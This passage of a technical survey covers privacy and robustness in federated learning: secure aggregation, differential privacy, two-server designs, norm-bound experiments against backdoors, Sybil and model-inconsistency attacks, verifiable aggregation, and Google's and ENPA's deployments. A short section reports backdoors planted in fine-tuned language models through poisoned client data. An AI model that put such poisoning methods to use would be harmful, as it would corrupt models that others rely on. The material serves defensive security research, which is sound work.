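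The attack does not break BREA's formal guarantee, which explicitly allows the server to learn the distances. More colluding clients can target more entries, though recovering a whole update this way would take about as many chosen vectors as there are parameters. *ByzSecAgg* (2023), a design that splits updates into parts to reduce communication, adds a second round of secret sharing so that the server learns distances only between whole updates. This prevents the extra leakage from distances between parts, but it does not prevent the attack above.

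RFLPA gives the server one similarity per client per round, and each similarity is a linear equation in the client's rescaled update. An honest-but-curious server would need about as many equations as parameters to solve for an update, and the update would have to stay the same while the server collected them. A malicious server could instead choose a reference that is zero except in one entry. With the reference (0, 1, 0), the update (3, 5, 4) has a similarity of $5/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.71, which shows that the second entry is large relative to the rest of the update. Clients receive the reference, so they could notice such an unusual one. Mai and colleagues suggest DP as a possible protection, but warn that limiting the leakage from similarities may make the results less useful.

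A single accept bit reveals less, but the bits accumulate over rounds. Aljumaily and colleagues compared how often their filter accepted sites with typical and unusual data over 30 attack-free rounds. With a loose norm bound, it accepted both groups over 99% of the time, so the bits revealed almost nothing. With a tight bound, it accepted the most typical third of sites 82.4% of the time and the most unusual third only 33.7%. A stricter filter can therefore reveal which sites have unusual data and exclude much of that data from the model.

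Filtering also changes which clients contribute to each round's sum. These changes help a server isolate individual updates by combining sums from different rounds, as in *Securing Secure Aggregation*. With the fixed batches that paper proposes, the server would have to reject a whole batch whenever one member failed the filter.

Servers can also hide the filter's decisions. Aljumaily and colleagues describe FLOD, an earlier two-server design that reveals only the weighted total. But hiding the decisions makes it harder to exclude repeat attackers or to show an honest client that its update was included. PVBRF-ID publishes its accept bits partly so that sites can check whether their updates were included.

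### Can two servers stay independent?

The fastest designs depend on two servers that do not collude. When Aljumaily and colleagues gave an attacker one server's shares, it learned nothing about the mix of data at each site. With both servers' shares, it did exactly as well as if it had read the updates directly.

Rathee and colleagues defend this approach by pointing out that organisations already operate such systems, including for Firefox's usage statistics and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications. They accept that trusting two servers is in theory a somewhat weaker basis for security than a hard mathematical problem, but argue that it makes systems far more practical. Prio3 allows more than two servers, and only one of them has to be honest to keep inputs confidential.

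Critics doubt that the servers would be independent. Ma and colleagues argue that an organisation can rarely achieve real isolation between two servers it runs itself, and that having an outside party run one adds engineering work and operational risk. They note that industry has consistently chosen a single server for federated learning. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* argues that non-colluding servers may be unrealistic in most use cases, and *Dual Defense* calls the assumption impractical.

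Existing deployments only partly address this criticism. They show that separate organisations can run such servers together, but the deployments for usage statistics and health data handle much smaller inputs than model updates. The servers may also be only partly independent. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that an oil company could run one server and a contractor the other, but a contractor that depends on the company for business may find it hard to refuse a request for its shares of the updates. Servers that keep old shares could also combine them years later, for instance if their operators merge.

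Single-server designs also depend on assumptions about collusion. BREA, RFLPA and Armadillo fail to protect updates if the server controls too many clients, and a company that issues the accounts may be able to create fake ones. Among two-server designs, PRECAD needs no limit on the share of colluding clients, but ELSA does need one against a malicious server, which could reject every honest client but one to isolate that client's update. To prevent this, the honest server releases a total only if it includes a minimum number of clients, and choosing that number requires an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Two servers are therefore the stronger choice when the second operator has its own reasons to refuse collusion, and a single server is stronger when outsiders can verify that most clients are real.

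## Attack experiments on protected training

Experiments can show how much integrity and confidentiality conflict in practice. Researchers turn on a privacy protection, attack the training and measure the damage. Some tests add noise to the updates that the server filters. Others allow the server only a norm bound on the updates, which it can enforce without reading them.

### Noise and filtering on phishing data

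Alongside their 2021 incompatibility theorem, Guerraoui and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise phishing websites. Their theory predicted that the conflict grows with model size, so they chose a tiny model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters. The dataset had 8,400 training records and 2,655 test records. Five of the 11 clients were malicious, and the server used MDA, the most tolerant rule in the theory.

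The malicious clients all sent the same vector, based on an estimate of the true gradient. In one attack, A Little Is Enough, they shifted each entry by 1.5 standard deviations of the honest values, which is small enough to look like normal variation. In the other, they reversed the gradient and shrank it to a tenth of its length.

With batches of 50 records, each protection worked on its own. Training reached its lowest loss within 100 steps under attack without noise, and within 50 steps with noise but no attack. MDA protected the model noticeably less well when clients added noise during an attack. With batches of 10, training could not cope with noise or an attack even on its own, but with batches of 500 it coped with both together.

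The variance-to-norm test gives similar results. With five attackers among 11 clients, MDA's limit for the ratio is 0.42. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, for example, the noise with batches of 50 is about 3.5 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows, so MDA fails the test. With batches of 500, the ratio falls to 0.35, which passes if gradients are near their maximum length and honest clients differ only in their noise.

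Such large batches require much more computation per step. Eleven clients with batches of 500 draw 5,500 records per step from a training set of 8,400, whereas batches of 10 were enough with no noise and no attack. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore call the conflict an antagonism rather than a strict impossibility. They also found that the model got worse only gradually as noise increased.

Part of the loss from combining the protections may come from averaging fewer updates rather than from failing to spot attackers. In the runs without an attack, the server averaged 11 honest updates, but MDA averages only six. Even if MDA picks exactly the six honest clients, the noise in its result is about 35% larger than in those runs.

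### Simulated banking and healthcare data

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, tested the same combination on a task meant to resemble fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. The data was synthetic because real records were not available. It had 12,000 records with 24 features, and about 30% of the records were in the minority class. Five of the 20 clients were malicious and reversed and doubled their updates before sending them. The runs with DP used local DP. The robust rule was a trimmed mean that dropped the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values for each parameter.

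The F1 score in the table measures how well the model finds the minority class without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

| Setting | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no protection | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Attack, DP only | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean only | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Attack, trimmed mean and DP | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Adding DP reduced the trimmed mean's F1 score by more than two thirds. The combination still scored about five times as high as DP alone, but neither model is much use, since always predicting the majority class would be right more often (about 70% of the time). Nayak did not test DP without an attack, so the results do not show how much of the harm came from noise interfering with filtering rather than from its effect on any training.

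The advantage of the combination over DP alone narrowed once $\epsilon$ fell below about 10. However, the formula used to calculate $\epsilon$ assumes that each client joins a round with probability 1/20, while in the algorithm all 20 clients send an update every round. Without that assumption, $\epsilon$ is 20 times as large, or about 186 instead of 9.3 for the main experiment. The filter's advantage therefore narrowed at a level where the formal privacy guarantee was already almost meaningless. The CafCor tests in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* were more successful, but also used a large $\epsilon$, above 26.

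### Training without a server

In fully decentralised training, clients exchange models with their neighbours and have to detect attackers themselves. In a TU Delft master's thesis, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, Palanciyan (2025) tested this with 20 clients, two of them malicious. The clients trained a network with about 102,000 parameters on handwritten digits for 50 rounds. Each client compared its neighbours' messages with the median and isolated neighbours that deviated too far.

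The thesis compared three privacy methods. One adds Gaussian noise to the messages, as in local DP, and another uses pairwise masks like those in secure aggregation. The third, subspace perturbation, confines the noise to parts of the messages that do not affect the final result.

Even with no attackers, stronger noise caused clients to flag more honest neighbours, and masks caused many false alarms throughout. The effect on accuracy was less straightforward. The table gives final test accuracy. For the two methods that use noise, it shows results at the strongest setting, a variance of 10,000.

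| Attack | No protection | Gaussian noise | Pairwise masks | Subspace perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| Random vectors | 53.1% | 92.2% | 57.1% | 47.0% |
| Noise added to updates | 93.5% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| A Little Is Enough | 94.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| Reversed updates | 97.3% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Wrong labels | 93.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

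The constant 92.2% suggests that strong Gaussian noise defended the model against random vectors only by stopping clients from learning from each other. The noise probably made every neighbour look suspicious, so clients isolated each other and trained alone on their own 3,000 or so images. Their accuracy on the training data reached 100% in the attack-free run, as expected from a network that has memorised a small dataset. Attackers cannot harm clients that ignore everyone, but this isolation also removes the benefit of training together.

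Differences of a few points in this table mean little, since the unprotected model did better under reversed updates than under no attack. Some of the attacks were also mild. In this version of the A Little Is Enough attack, attackers shifted their updates by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 in the phishing test. Neither Palanciyan nor Nayak tested attackers that adapt to the detector, which both left for future work.

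### Norm bounds against backdoors

A norm bound limits an update equally whether the server reads the update or checks a proof, so researchers can test the bound without running the cryptography.

Lycklama and colleagues did this for RoFL, their system for proving such bounds. They assumed more capable attackers than most experimenters do, ones who knew the bound and used three methods designed to get around it. One kept the update within the bound throughout the attacker's own training, another changed parameters that honest clients rarely update, and the third simulated future rounds to find a change that would last.

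The attackers wanted the model to misclassify either common inputs or rare ones that hardly any honest client had in its data.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,383 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Common target | 7 read as 1 | Green cars labelled as birds |
| Rare target | European-style 7 read as 1 | Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks |

Without a bound, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for CIFAR-10. Bounds of 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped this attack with all three methods.

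Next, the attacker controlled one client in every round. With a suitable bound, the backdoor for common inputs worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. The success rate of the backdoor for rare inputs rose slowly, reaching 50% after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for CIFAR-10. Honest clients keep correcting mistakes on common inputs, but they have few examples that would correct mistakes on rare ones. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a pattern of pixels, which raised the backdoor's success by more than 85% for the digits and 25% for CIFAR-10.

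When the attack targeted rare inputs, training on falsified data worked nearly as well as sending a specially crafted update, so proofs of correct training would not stop it. A tighter bound would not stop it either, unless the bound also kept the model from learning about unusual but genuine data.

To control one client in every round, an attacker must compromise more than one. In the digits test, the server picks any given client about once in 113 rounds, so an attacker needs about 113 of the 3,383 clients to have one in each round on average. Lycklama and colleagues consider such a steady presence unlikely in large deployments, where 1% of clients can be hundreds of thousands of devices. But in the CIFAR-10 test, where 40 of 100 clients take part in each round, two or three compromised clients give about the same average.

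The bound also stopped protecting common inputs when more of each round's clients were malicious. The attack on the digits almost always failed when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time when 26.7% were.

The bound must also suit the honest updates, which shrink as training progresses. For the digits, a bound of 10 was loose enough for attackers to exploit, while 0.1 slowed training. Lycklama and colleagues therefore had clients report the lengths of their updates and set the bound at 1.5 times the median length. Stephan (2025), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, also found limits to fixed clipping, and his adaptive method, ARC, improved results under attack, especially when clients' data differed.

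### Fine-tuning language models

These image classifiers are much smaller than language models. With the same noise per entry, going from 69 parameters to 8 billion makes the norm of the noise vector about 10,800 times as large. Fine-tuning often changes only a small part of a language model, which reduces the total noise but does not stop backdoors.

In the *ProtegoFed* (2026) experiments, fine-tuned language models began to show backdoor behaviour when about 2% of the training data was poisoned, and the effect was pronounced at around 10%. Existing defences did poorly in a test where 10% of the data at each of ten clients was poisoned. When the poison is spread this evenly, a rule that looks for unusual clients has few differences to detect, even if it can read every update.

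*FedGraph* (2026) reports better results against backdoors from poisoned data, using a defence that clusters clients by similarity. Combining this defence with secure aggregation would require computation on hidden updates, as in BREA and RFLPA. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the attacker is the server, and adding noise did not prevent it from poisoning the model, with or without secure aggregation.

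### Fake clients

An attacker may be able to register fake devices instead of breaking into real ones, which is called a Sybil attack. Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposed two such attacks on RoFL but tested neither. In the first, fake clients keep the attacker steadily present in training, which a backdoor for rare inputs requires. In the second, they report large update lengths to raise the median and loosen the norm bound.

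The second attack is weak until fake clients are close to a majority. If 20% of clients report enormous lengths, the median moves to about the 63rd percentile of the honest lengths, and with 40% it moves to the 83rd. The attacker can set the median freely only by controlling more than half the clients. Deshmukh accepts that fake clients would visibly damage the model long before they reached a majority.

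The experiments in *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compared attackers who control real devices with attackers who only create fake clients. The attackers tried to reduce overall accuracy instead of planting backdoors. The experiments also included a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients use the generated images to estimate what honest updates look like, then craft harmful updates that fit within the norm bound.

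The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a norm bound of 0.5 and 10% malicious clients. About 1,000 clients took part, 25 of them in each round. The costs assume that an attacker can rent a hacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application.

| Real devices compromised | Fake clients | Cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 110 | $111 | 49.5% |
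| 3 | 108 | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 | 106 | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 | 0 | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The attacker thus needed only a few real devices to get most of the effect of a hundred, at about a twentieth of the price. The prices are illustrative, but the ranking should hold wherever fake clients are much cheaper than real ones.

Reading every update would not have helped in this case. When the server used the median instead of the norm bound, 100 compromised clients reduced accuracy to 33.1%. On a set of handwritten characters with 30% of clients compromised, loosening the norm bound from 0.5 to 2 increased the loss in accuracy from 29.9 to 34.6 points.

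### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Most of the experiments above assume that between 10% and 45% of clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that these shares are far too high to be realistic in large deployments. To control 25% of the clients of a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only falsify data, and 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and send arbitrary updates.

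Their argument is partly economic. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each. The attacker must also avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too, which puts the attack outside the usual threat model.

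They tested these shares on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, using attacks designed to lower overall accuracy. The table shows the results when the server used plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% falsify data | 0.01% send arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

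When the server used existing robust aggregation rules, even 1% malicious clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. The attackers knew the server's rule and adjusted their updates to get past it. Bounding the norm of each update protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did, and limiting how much data each client could contribute was highly effective against falsified data.

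If this is right, much of the conflict between confidentiality and integrity disappears in large deployments, because a norm bound is one of the few defences that work well with secure aggregation. The results are less reassuring about plain averaging, which Shejwalkar and colleagues call highly robust. Two of the three models lost 9 or 10 percentage points of accuracy when one client in 10,000 was malicious. Elsewhere, they describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a commercial service.

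Shejwalkar and colleagues also left backdoors out of their experiments. They measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor for rare inputs barely affects. Lycklama and colleagues accept that attackers are rare in large deployments and that norm bounds are valuable there, but their own tests show that a persistent attacker can still plant such a backdoor.

The assumption about fake clients is more contentious. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks them, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, agree that services such as Google's keyboard have this protection. But they argue that applications built on less secure third-party software may lack it, and that more than 10% of clients could plausibly be malicious there. Later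 attack research has partly adopted the stricter assumptions. For example, the experiments in *BadSampler* (2024) stay within all the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

Percentages this small are impossible in a group of 20 hospitals, where one compromised member is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that falsified data did no harm in groups of this kind, even with plain averaging. They think members are unlikely to send arbitrary updates, because they are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. That argument depends on the members' security and good faith, which a training experiment cannot test.

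## How a failure of one guarantee can break the other

Most of the attacks in the experiments above aimed to damage the model, but an attacker can also interfere with training to learn someone else's data. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because a dishonest server can influence the updates before clients mask them, and dishonest clients can change how much the finished model reveals about that data. Developers therefore cannot secure confidentiality first and add integrity later.

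### Different models for different clients

The security proof for secure aggregation treats each client's update as fixed and shows that the server learns only the sum. In training, however, each client computes its update from the model the server sends. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can exploit this dependence to isolate one client's update without breaking the cryptography.

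Some models produce an update of zero whatever data a client trains them on. If the server sends the real model to one client and a model of this kind to all the others, the sum of the updates equals the chosen client's update. The server can then run a gradient inversion attack on that update, as if there were no secure aggregation. Lam and colleagues needed sums from many rounds to separate the clients' updates, but this attack takes one round per client and works with any number of participants.

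Clients that receive the altered model could detect that their gradient is zero and stop participating, which would leave the server with too few participants to unmask the sum. The targeted client can't detect the attack this way because it receives the real model.

A second version of the attack is harder to detect. The server retrains most of the target's model so that one small part of the target's update is non-zero only if a particular record is in the target's batch. It makes a much smaller change to the model it sends the other clients, so that the same part of their updates stays at zero. In tests on three image datasets, Pasquini and colleagues needed only two of the network's parameters for this part. The attack detected every record that was present, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images. Most of the information in the other clients' updates stays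 hidden, but the server learns whether the target's data includes the record.

Central DP does not help, because a malicious server can leave out the noise. If each client instead adds a small share of the noise under secure aggregation, the sum still contains noise from every client. But the server can now trace any leaked information to one client, and clients that collude with the server can omit their shares.

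### Malicious data that exposes other people's records

Clients can also use an attack on integrity to break confidentiality. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker who adds records to the training data once and can then only query the finished model.

The attacker wants the model to depend as much as possible on whether a particular record is in the training data. Suppose a model classifies each input by a majority vote among the most similar training records. If the attacker's records make the vote close enough, that record decides it, so the model's answer reveals whether the record is present. Neural networks are rarely this simple, but malicious data can turn an ordinary record into an outlier, which has more influence on the model. The attack had the largest effect on records that were previously the best protected.

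| What the attacker wants to learn | Measure | No malicious data | With malicious data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image was in the training data | Share of members found | 7% | 59% |
| A person's gender | Share of women identified | 1% | 30% |
| A secret six-digit number in a text | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

The first two rows are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The image attack needed only eight malicious records, or 0.02% of the data. The result for the secret number assumes that the attacker could also choose the text just before it. When that text was fixed, malicious data reduced the guesswork by a factor of only about 3.5.

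These attacks target records that the attacker already knows, at least in part. In another experiment, which is closer to two hospitals training a model together, two parties each supplied 12,500 images, and one chose its data to try to expose all of the other's. This malicious data raised the share of the honest party's images that the attacker could identify from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To identify half of the images, the attacker needed a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% without the malicious data.

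The attack would work even if the two parties ran the whole training under flawless secure computation, because it makes the agreed output itself reveal more. Tramèr and colleagues therefore question the value of cryptographic privacy guarantees when participants can choose their own data.

*TabPATE* (2026) later found the same effect in a model that, like a language model, receives labelled examples as context and uses them to classify new records. Adding 20 malicious records to the context raised the average score for membership inference from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect varied widely between datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker identified 99.8% of the members in a set of German credit records but only 15% in a set of blood-donation records.

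Robust aggregation is not a reliable remedy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studied malicious clients that try to reconstruct other clients' data, and found that robust rules sometimes made reconstruction easier than it was with no defence. In one case, the rule restored some of the accuracy lost to the attack but increased the leakage.

Differential privacy limits the leakage because its bound holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding defence that caps each record's loss during training. A moderate cap weakened the attack on single images but had no effect on the attack that targeted all of the other party's images. A very tight cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, but malicious data could still triple the attacker's success.

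### Checking that every client has the same model

Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to stop a server from sending clients different models. In the first, each client signs a hash, or short digest, of the model it received, and the server forwards the signed hashes to the other clients. A client stops if any hash differs from its own. The server cannot forge the signatures as long as clients know each other's public keys, and secure aggregation against a malicious server already requires this. The check adds a round of communication unless clients can combine it with setting up their masks.

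The second method makes the masks depend on the model and needs no extra round. In the earlier example with three clients, client 3 shared the masks 5 with client 1 and 8 with client 2. Suppose client 3 now receives a different model, so it computes the masks 17 and 60 instead. If its update is 40 and the others' updates are 0, the three messages add up to −24. With real masks, the total would be a random number that reveals nothing.

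Later designs use similar checks. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), several intermediate servers relay authentication codes for the model, and a client that receives conflicting codes stops taking part. In *NOMAI* (2026), the committees that run the computation first compare the models they received and abort if the models differ. None of these checks suits asynchronous training, where clients work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues considered an efficient solution for that case an open problem.

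A server can also pass these checks by sending every client the same manipulated model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious server chooses the model's parameters to recover clients' inputs exactly. Even with secure aggregation, the server could recover the inputs over enough rounds, though it might not know which client each one came from.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reduces this risk by revealing an entry of the sum only if at least a set number of honest clients contributed to it. The protection holds against a malicious server and targets attacks that rely on most clients contributing nothing to an entry.

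Clients can also inspect the model for signs of manipulation, but *Hear No Evil* (2025) found little systematic research on how to do so. *When the Aggregator Cheats* tested a simple check in which clients compare the size of the latest change to the model with the sizes of earlier changes. This caught large alterations but was of limited use against an attacker who kept the change to a normal size. A stronger check would confirm that the new model was correctly computed from the clients' updates.

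### Proving that the server added correctly

Verifiable aggregation lets clients check that the server's total is the sum of what they sent. The commitments described earlier make this possible. In the example modulo 23, the commitments to 5 and 3 multiplied to give 2. If the server reports a total of 8 and random numbers that add up to 6, anyone can compute 2 from those values. If it reports a total of 9 instead, the result is 4 rather than 2, which exposes the false total.

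Checking the sum is useful only if clients also compute the next model from it or verify that the server did so correctly. Otherwise, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, the server can prove that the sum is right and then send a different model.

In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the server gives clients a zero-knowledge proof that the total is the sum of the updates in their signed commitments, so the server cannot replace an update or add one of its own. Each client should also check that its commitment is on the list of commitments, since the server could otherwise leave out both the commitment and the update.

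Generating the proof took about 55 minutes for an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, and verifying it took roughly half as long. Committing to an update took each client 10 to 20 minutes even for a model half that size. Blockchain operators can verify the proof for the clients without seeing the updates, but clients must then wait about 15 minutes on Ethereum, or an hour on Bitcoin, for the result to become final.

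The server in zkFL receives every update unprotected, so the design provides integrity against the server but no confidentiality from it. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on clients' data to future work.

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) hides the trained model from the server as well, which matters if, for example, companies plan to sell it. The server adds the masked updates but never learns how to unmask the total. The clients exchange the information needed for unmasking in encrypted form and remove the masks themselves.

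The clients check the total using a random vector, which they derive from a hash of the masked total they received. Suppose three clients hold (2, 1), (3, 4) and (1, 5), which add up to (6, 10), and the server changes the total to (7, 10). If the random vector is (5, 2), the clients' dot products with it are 12, 23 and 15, which add up to 50. The false total's dot product with the same vector is 55, so the clients detect the change.

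The order of these steps matters because a server that knew the vector (5, 2) in advance could add (2, −5) to the total without changing the dot product. Some earlier schemes therefore rely on clients keeping the vector secret. In EIFL, any change to the total produces a new, unpredictable vector, so nobody has to keep it secret.

With 100 clients and updates of 100,000 entries, verification took about 0.17 seconds of each client's 8.8 seconds of computing time. It added about 8 KB to roughly 940 KB of communication. Hiding the model took about 4 milliseconds, compared with 31 seconds in an earlier scheme, VCD-FL. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.0% to 78.2%, mainly because EIFL rounds the updates to 16 bits.

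The paper's formulas use the same seeds to mask a client's dot product and its update. If an implementation also reused the same random numbers for both, the server could subtract one masked value from another and obtain an equation about the client's update. To prevent this, the implementation would need to generate different random numbers from each seed for the two masks. Each client also holds a copy of the model, so any client could reveal it to the server.

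Del Pozzo and colleagues replace the single server with several aggregators and assume that fewer than a third of them are malicious. Each aggregator coordinates a group of clients, and the groups change every round. Each client masks its update, adds a little noise and sends every aggregator an encrypted piece of the mask. The aggregators can then work together to unmask a group's total, but not an individual update.

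A malicious coordinator might request two totals for the same group, with one client swapped for another, and subtract them to find the difference between the two clients' updates. Suppose there are ten aggregators, three of them malicious, and seven must each supply a piece to unmask a total. Even with all three malicious aggregators helping, each total needs at least four honest ones. If each honest aggregator helps with only one total, unmasking both would take eight honest aggregators, but there are only seven.

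At the end of a round, the aggregators check the new model and sign it. A client receives one combined signature, which proves that so many aggregators approved the model that at least one of them must be honest. Comparing hashes would not work, because slow connections can leave honest aggregators with slightly different models.

Checking a signature takes clients much less computation than verifying zkFL's proof, but the system needs several independent aggregators. In tests with 1,000 clients and updates of 25,000 entries, the cryptography took about a tenth as long as training when clients held larger datasets. Tolerating more malicious aggregators requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

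*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a simpler check with three servers. Each server computes the new model from its shares, and the servers compare hashes, which exposes any single server that has altered its shares.

### Correct sums of bad updates

A proof of correct summation cannot detect a poisoned update. In the earlier example, two honest clients sent 2 and 3, and an attacker sent 295 to make the average 100. An honest server would report a total of 300, and every check in the previous section would accept it. Wang and colleagues do not address malicious clients, while Liao and colleagues and Del Pozzo and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol.

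Input validation lets clients prove to the server that their updates obey a rule, but it gives them no evidence about what the server does next. If the server attacks by sending different clients different models, every update can still pass a norm bound, since a zero update is within any bound. The sum is also correct, so a proof of summation alone would not reveal the attack either.

| Who misbehaves | What they do | What covers it |
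|---|---|---|
| Client | Sends an update that breaks the rule | Input validation |
| Client | Trains on malicious data but obeys the rule | DP limits the leakage |
| Server | Sends clients different models | Signed hashes, or masks that depend on the model |
| Server | Reports a false total | zkFL, EIFL or the aggregators' signatures |
| Server and client together | Agree on a false total | Neither kind of check on its own |

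The last row shows why designers cannot treat the two problems separately. In the EIFL example, the server's false total of (7, 10) failed the check because its dot product was 55, while the clients' dot products added up to 50. If the third client reports 20 instead of 15, the false total passes. The result is the same as if that client had submitted (2, 5) instead of (1, 5), so no check of the sum alone could distinguish the two cases. Liao and colleagues exclude this kind of collusion because earlier work found verification infeasible when clients help the server cheat.

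A combined design could use the same commitments for both checks. Each client would prove that its committed update satisfies a norm bound, and the server would prove that the total matches the commitments. But a malicious server could accept an accomplice's invalid proof, so the other clients would have to verify the norm proofs too. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a server took about 15 seconds to check 1,000 such proofs for a small model, and phones would take longer. Confidentiality against a malicious server would also be hard to prove when clients have to commit to their masks.

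## What deployed systems do, including trusted hardware

Organisations that learn from millions of devices have mostly used simpler protections than the combined designs above. For years, Google trained its keyboard models with secure aggregation and noise added by its own server. Health authorities and the browser maker Mozilla have collected statistics through pairs of servers run by different organisations. More recently, Google has moved keyboard training into trusted hardware, where an approved program can read every contribution but the machine's operator is not supposed to.

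### Google's keyboard models

Google adopted federated learning early for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The models predict the next word, suggest endings for phrases and re-rank candidate words. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes training that combines secure aggregation with DP-FTRL, an algorithm for central differential privacy.

Google chose DP-FTRL because it doesn't require the server to pick clients at random. Many privacy calculations assume random selection in each round, which hides whose data was used. But Google has little control over when phones take part, since they train only when idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. DP-FTRL correlates the noise between rounds so that much of it cancels as updates accumulate. Its guarantee depends on how often the same phone takes part, so Google let each phone contribute only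 once in a set period, such as 144 hours.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models trained with federated learning and differential privacy. Their $\epsilon$ ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with $\delta=10^{-10}$. At the upper end, one phone's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 900,000. These guarantees hold only if Google's server adds the noise as promised. Secure aggregation hides each update, but the server still receives the exact sum, and outsiders cannot check what it does with that sum.

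Google also tried having the phones add the noise, for a model that helps users select text on Android. The noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google relied on testing whether the model had memorised planted secrets.

The system offers little protection against a malicious phone. The server cannot read individual updates, so each phone has to clip its own, and secure aggregation does not check that it did. The group-privacy argument therefore cannot be used to limit the damage, because it only holds if the server enforces the clipping. The main defence is to keep fake and modified devices out. Critics such as Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Google's keyboard is protected against fake accounts.

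Less is public about Apple's federated system, which has trained models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system encrypts contributions with keys that last one round, aggregates them in memory and applies DP, but that Apple has not published the code for either the phones or the servers. A later Apple design relies on its aggregators not colluding.

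Meta's Papaya system uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. Phones mask their updates with random numbers generated from a seed and send the encrypted seed to the TEE, which helps the server unmask only the sum of the updates. Outsiders cannot verify this system either.

### Exposure Notifications Private Analytics

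During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that warned phone users of possible exposure to the virus. Health authorities wanted to know how many warnings phones displayed without learning who had received one. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a solution based on Prio, which involved five organisations in the United States:

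1. Each phone writes its answer as a row of zeros with a 1 in the range that contains its value. It flips each entry with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, splits the row into two secret shares and encrypts each share for a different server.
2. A server run by Apple or Google checks that the message comes from a genuine device and removes identifying details such as the internet address. It cannot decrypt the shares.
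3. One share goes to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the website-certificate service Let's Encrypt, and the other to the National Cancer Institute. Their servers jointly check that every entry is 0 or 1, and each adds up its shares of the valid rows.
4. The MITRE Corporation combines the two totals for the health authority. It discards a batch if the two servers accepted different sets of phones.

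The check stops a malicious phone from adding more than 1 to any count, but the phone can still falsely add 1 to every count. The servers cannot require exactly one 1 per row, because the random flips occasionally produce extra 1s.

The flips alone give $\epsilon=8$, which is weak protection. But health authorities see only totals, and the combined randomness of many phones hides each phone's answer much better. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, the bound on $\epsilon$ falls to 0.84 for 100,000 phones and 0.06 for ten million, though it stays at 8 for 10,000. If the two servers colluded, only a phone's own flips would protect its answer.

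Adding so little noise on each phone also helps integrity. The attacks that Cheu and colleagues studied rely on the server magnifying every report to correct for heavy noise. In ENPA the correction factor is only 1.0007, so a phone gains almost nothing by skipping the flips.

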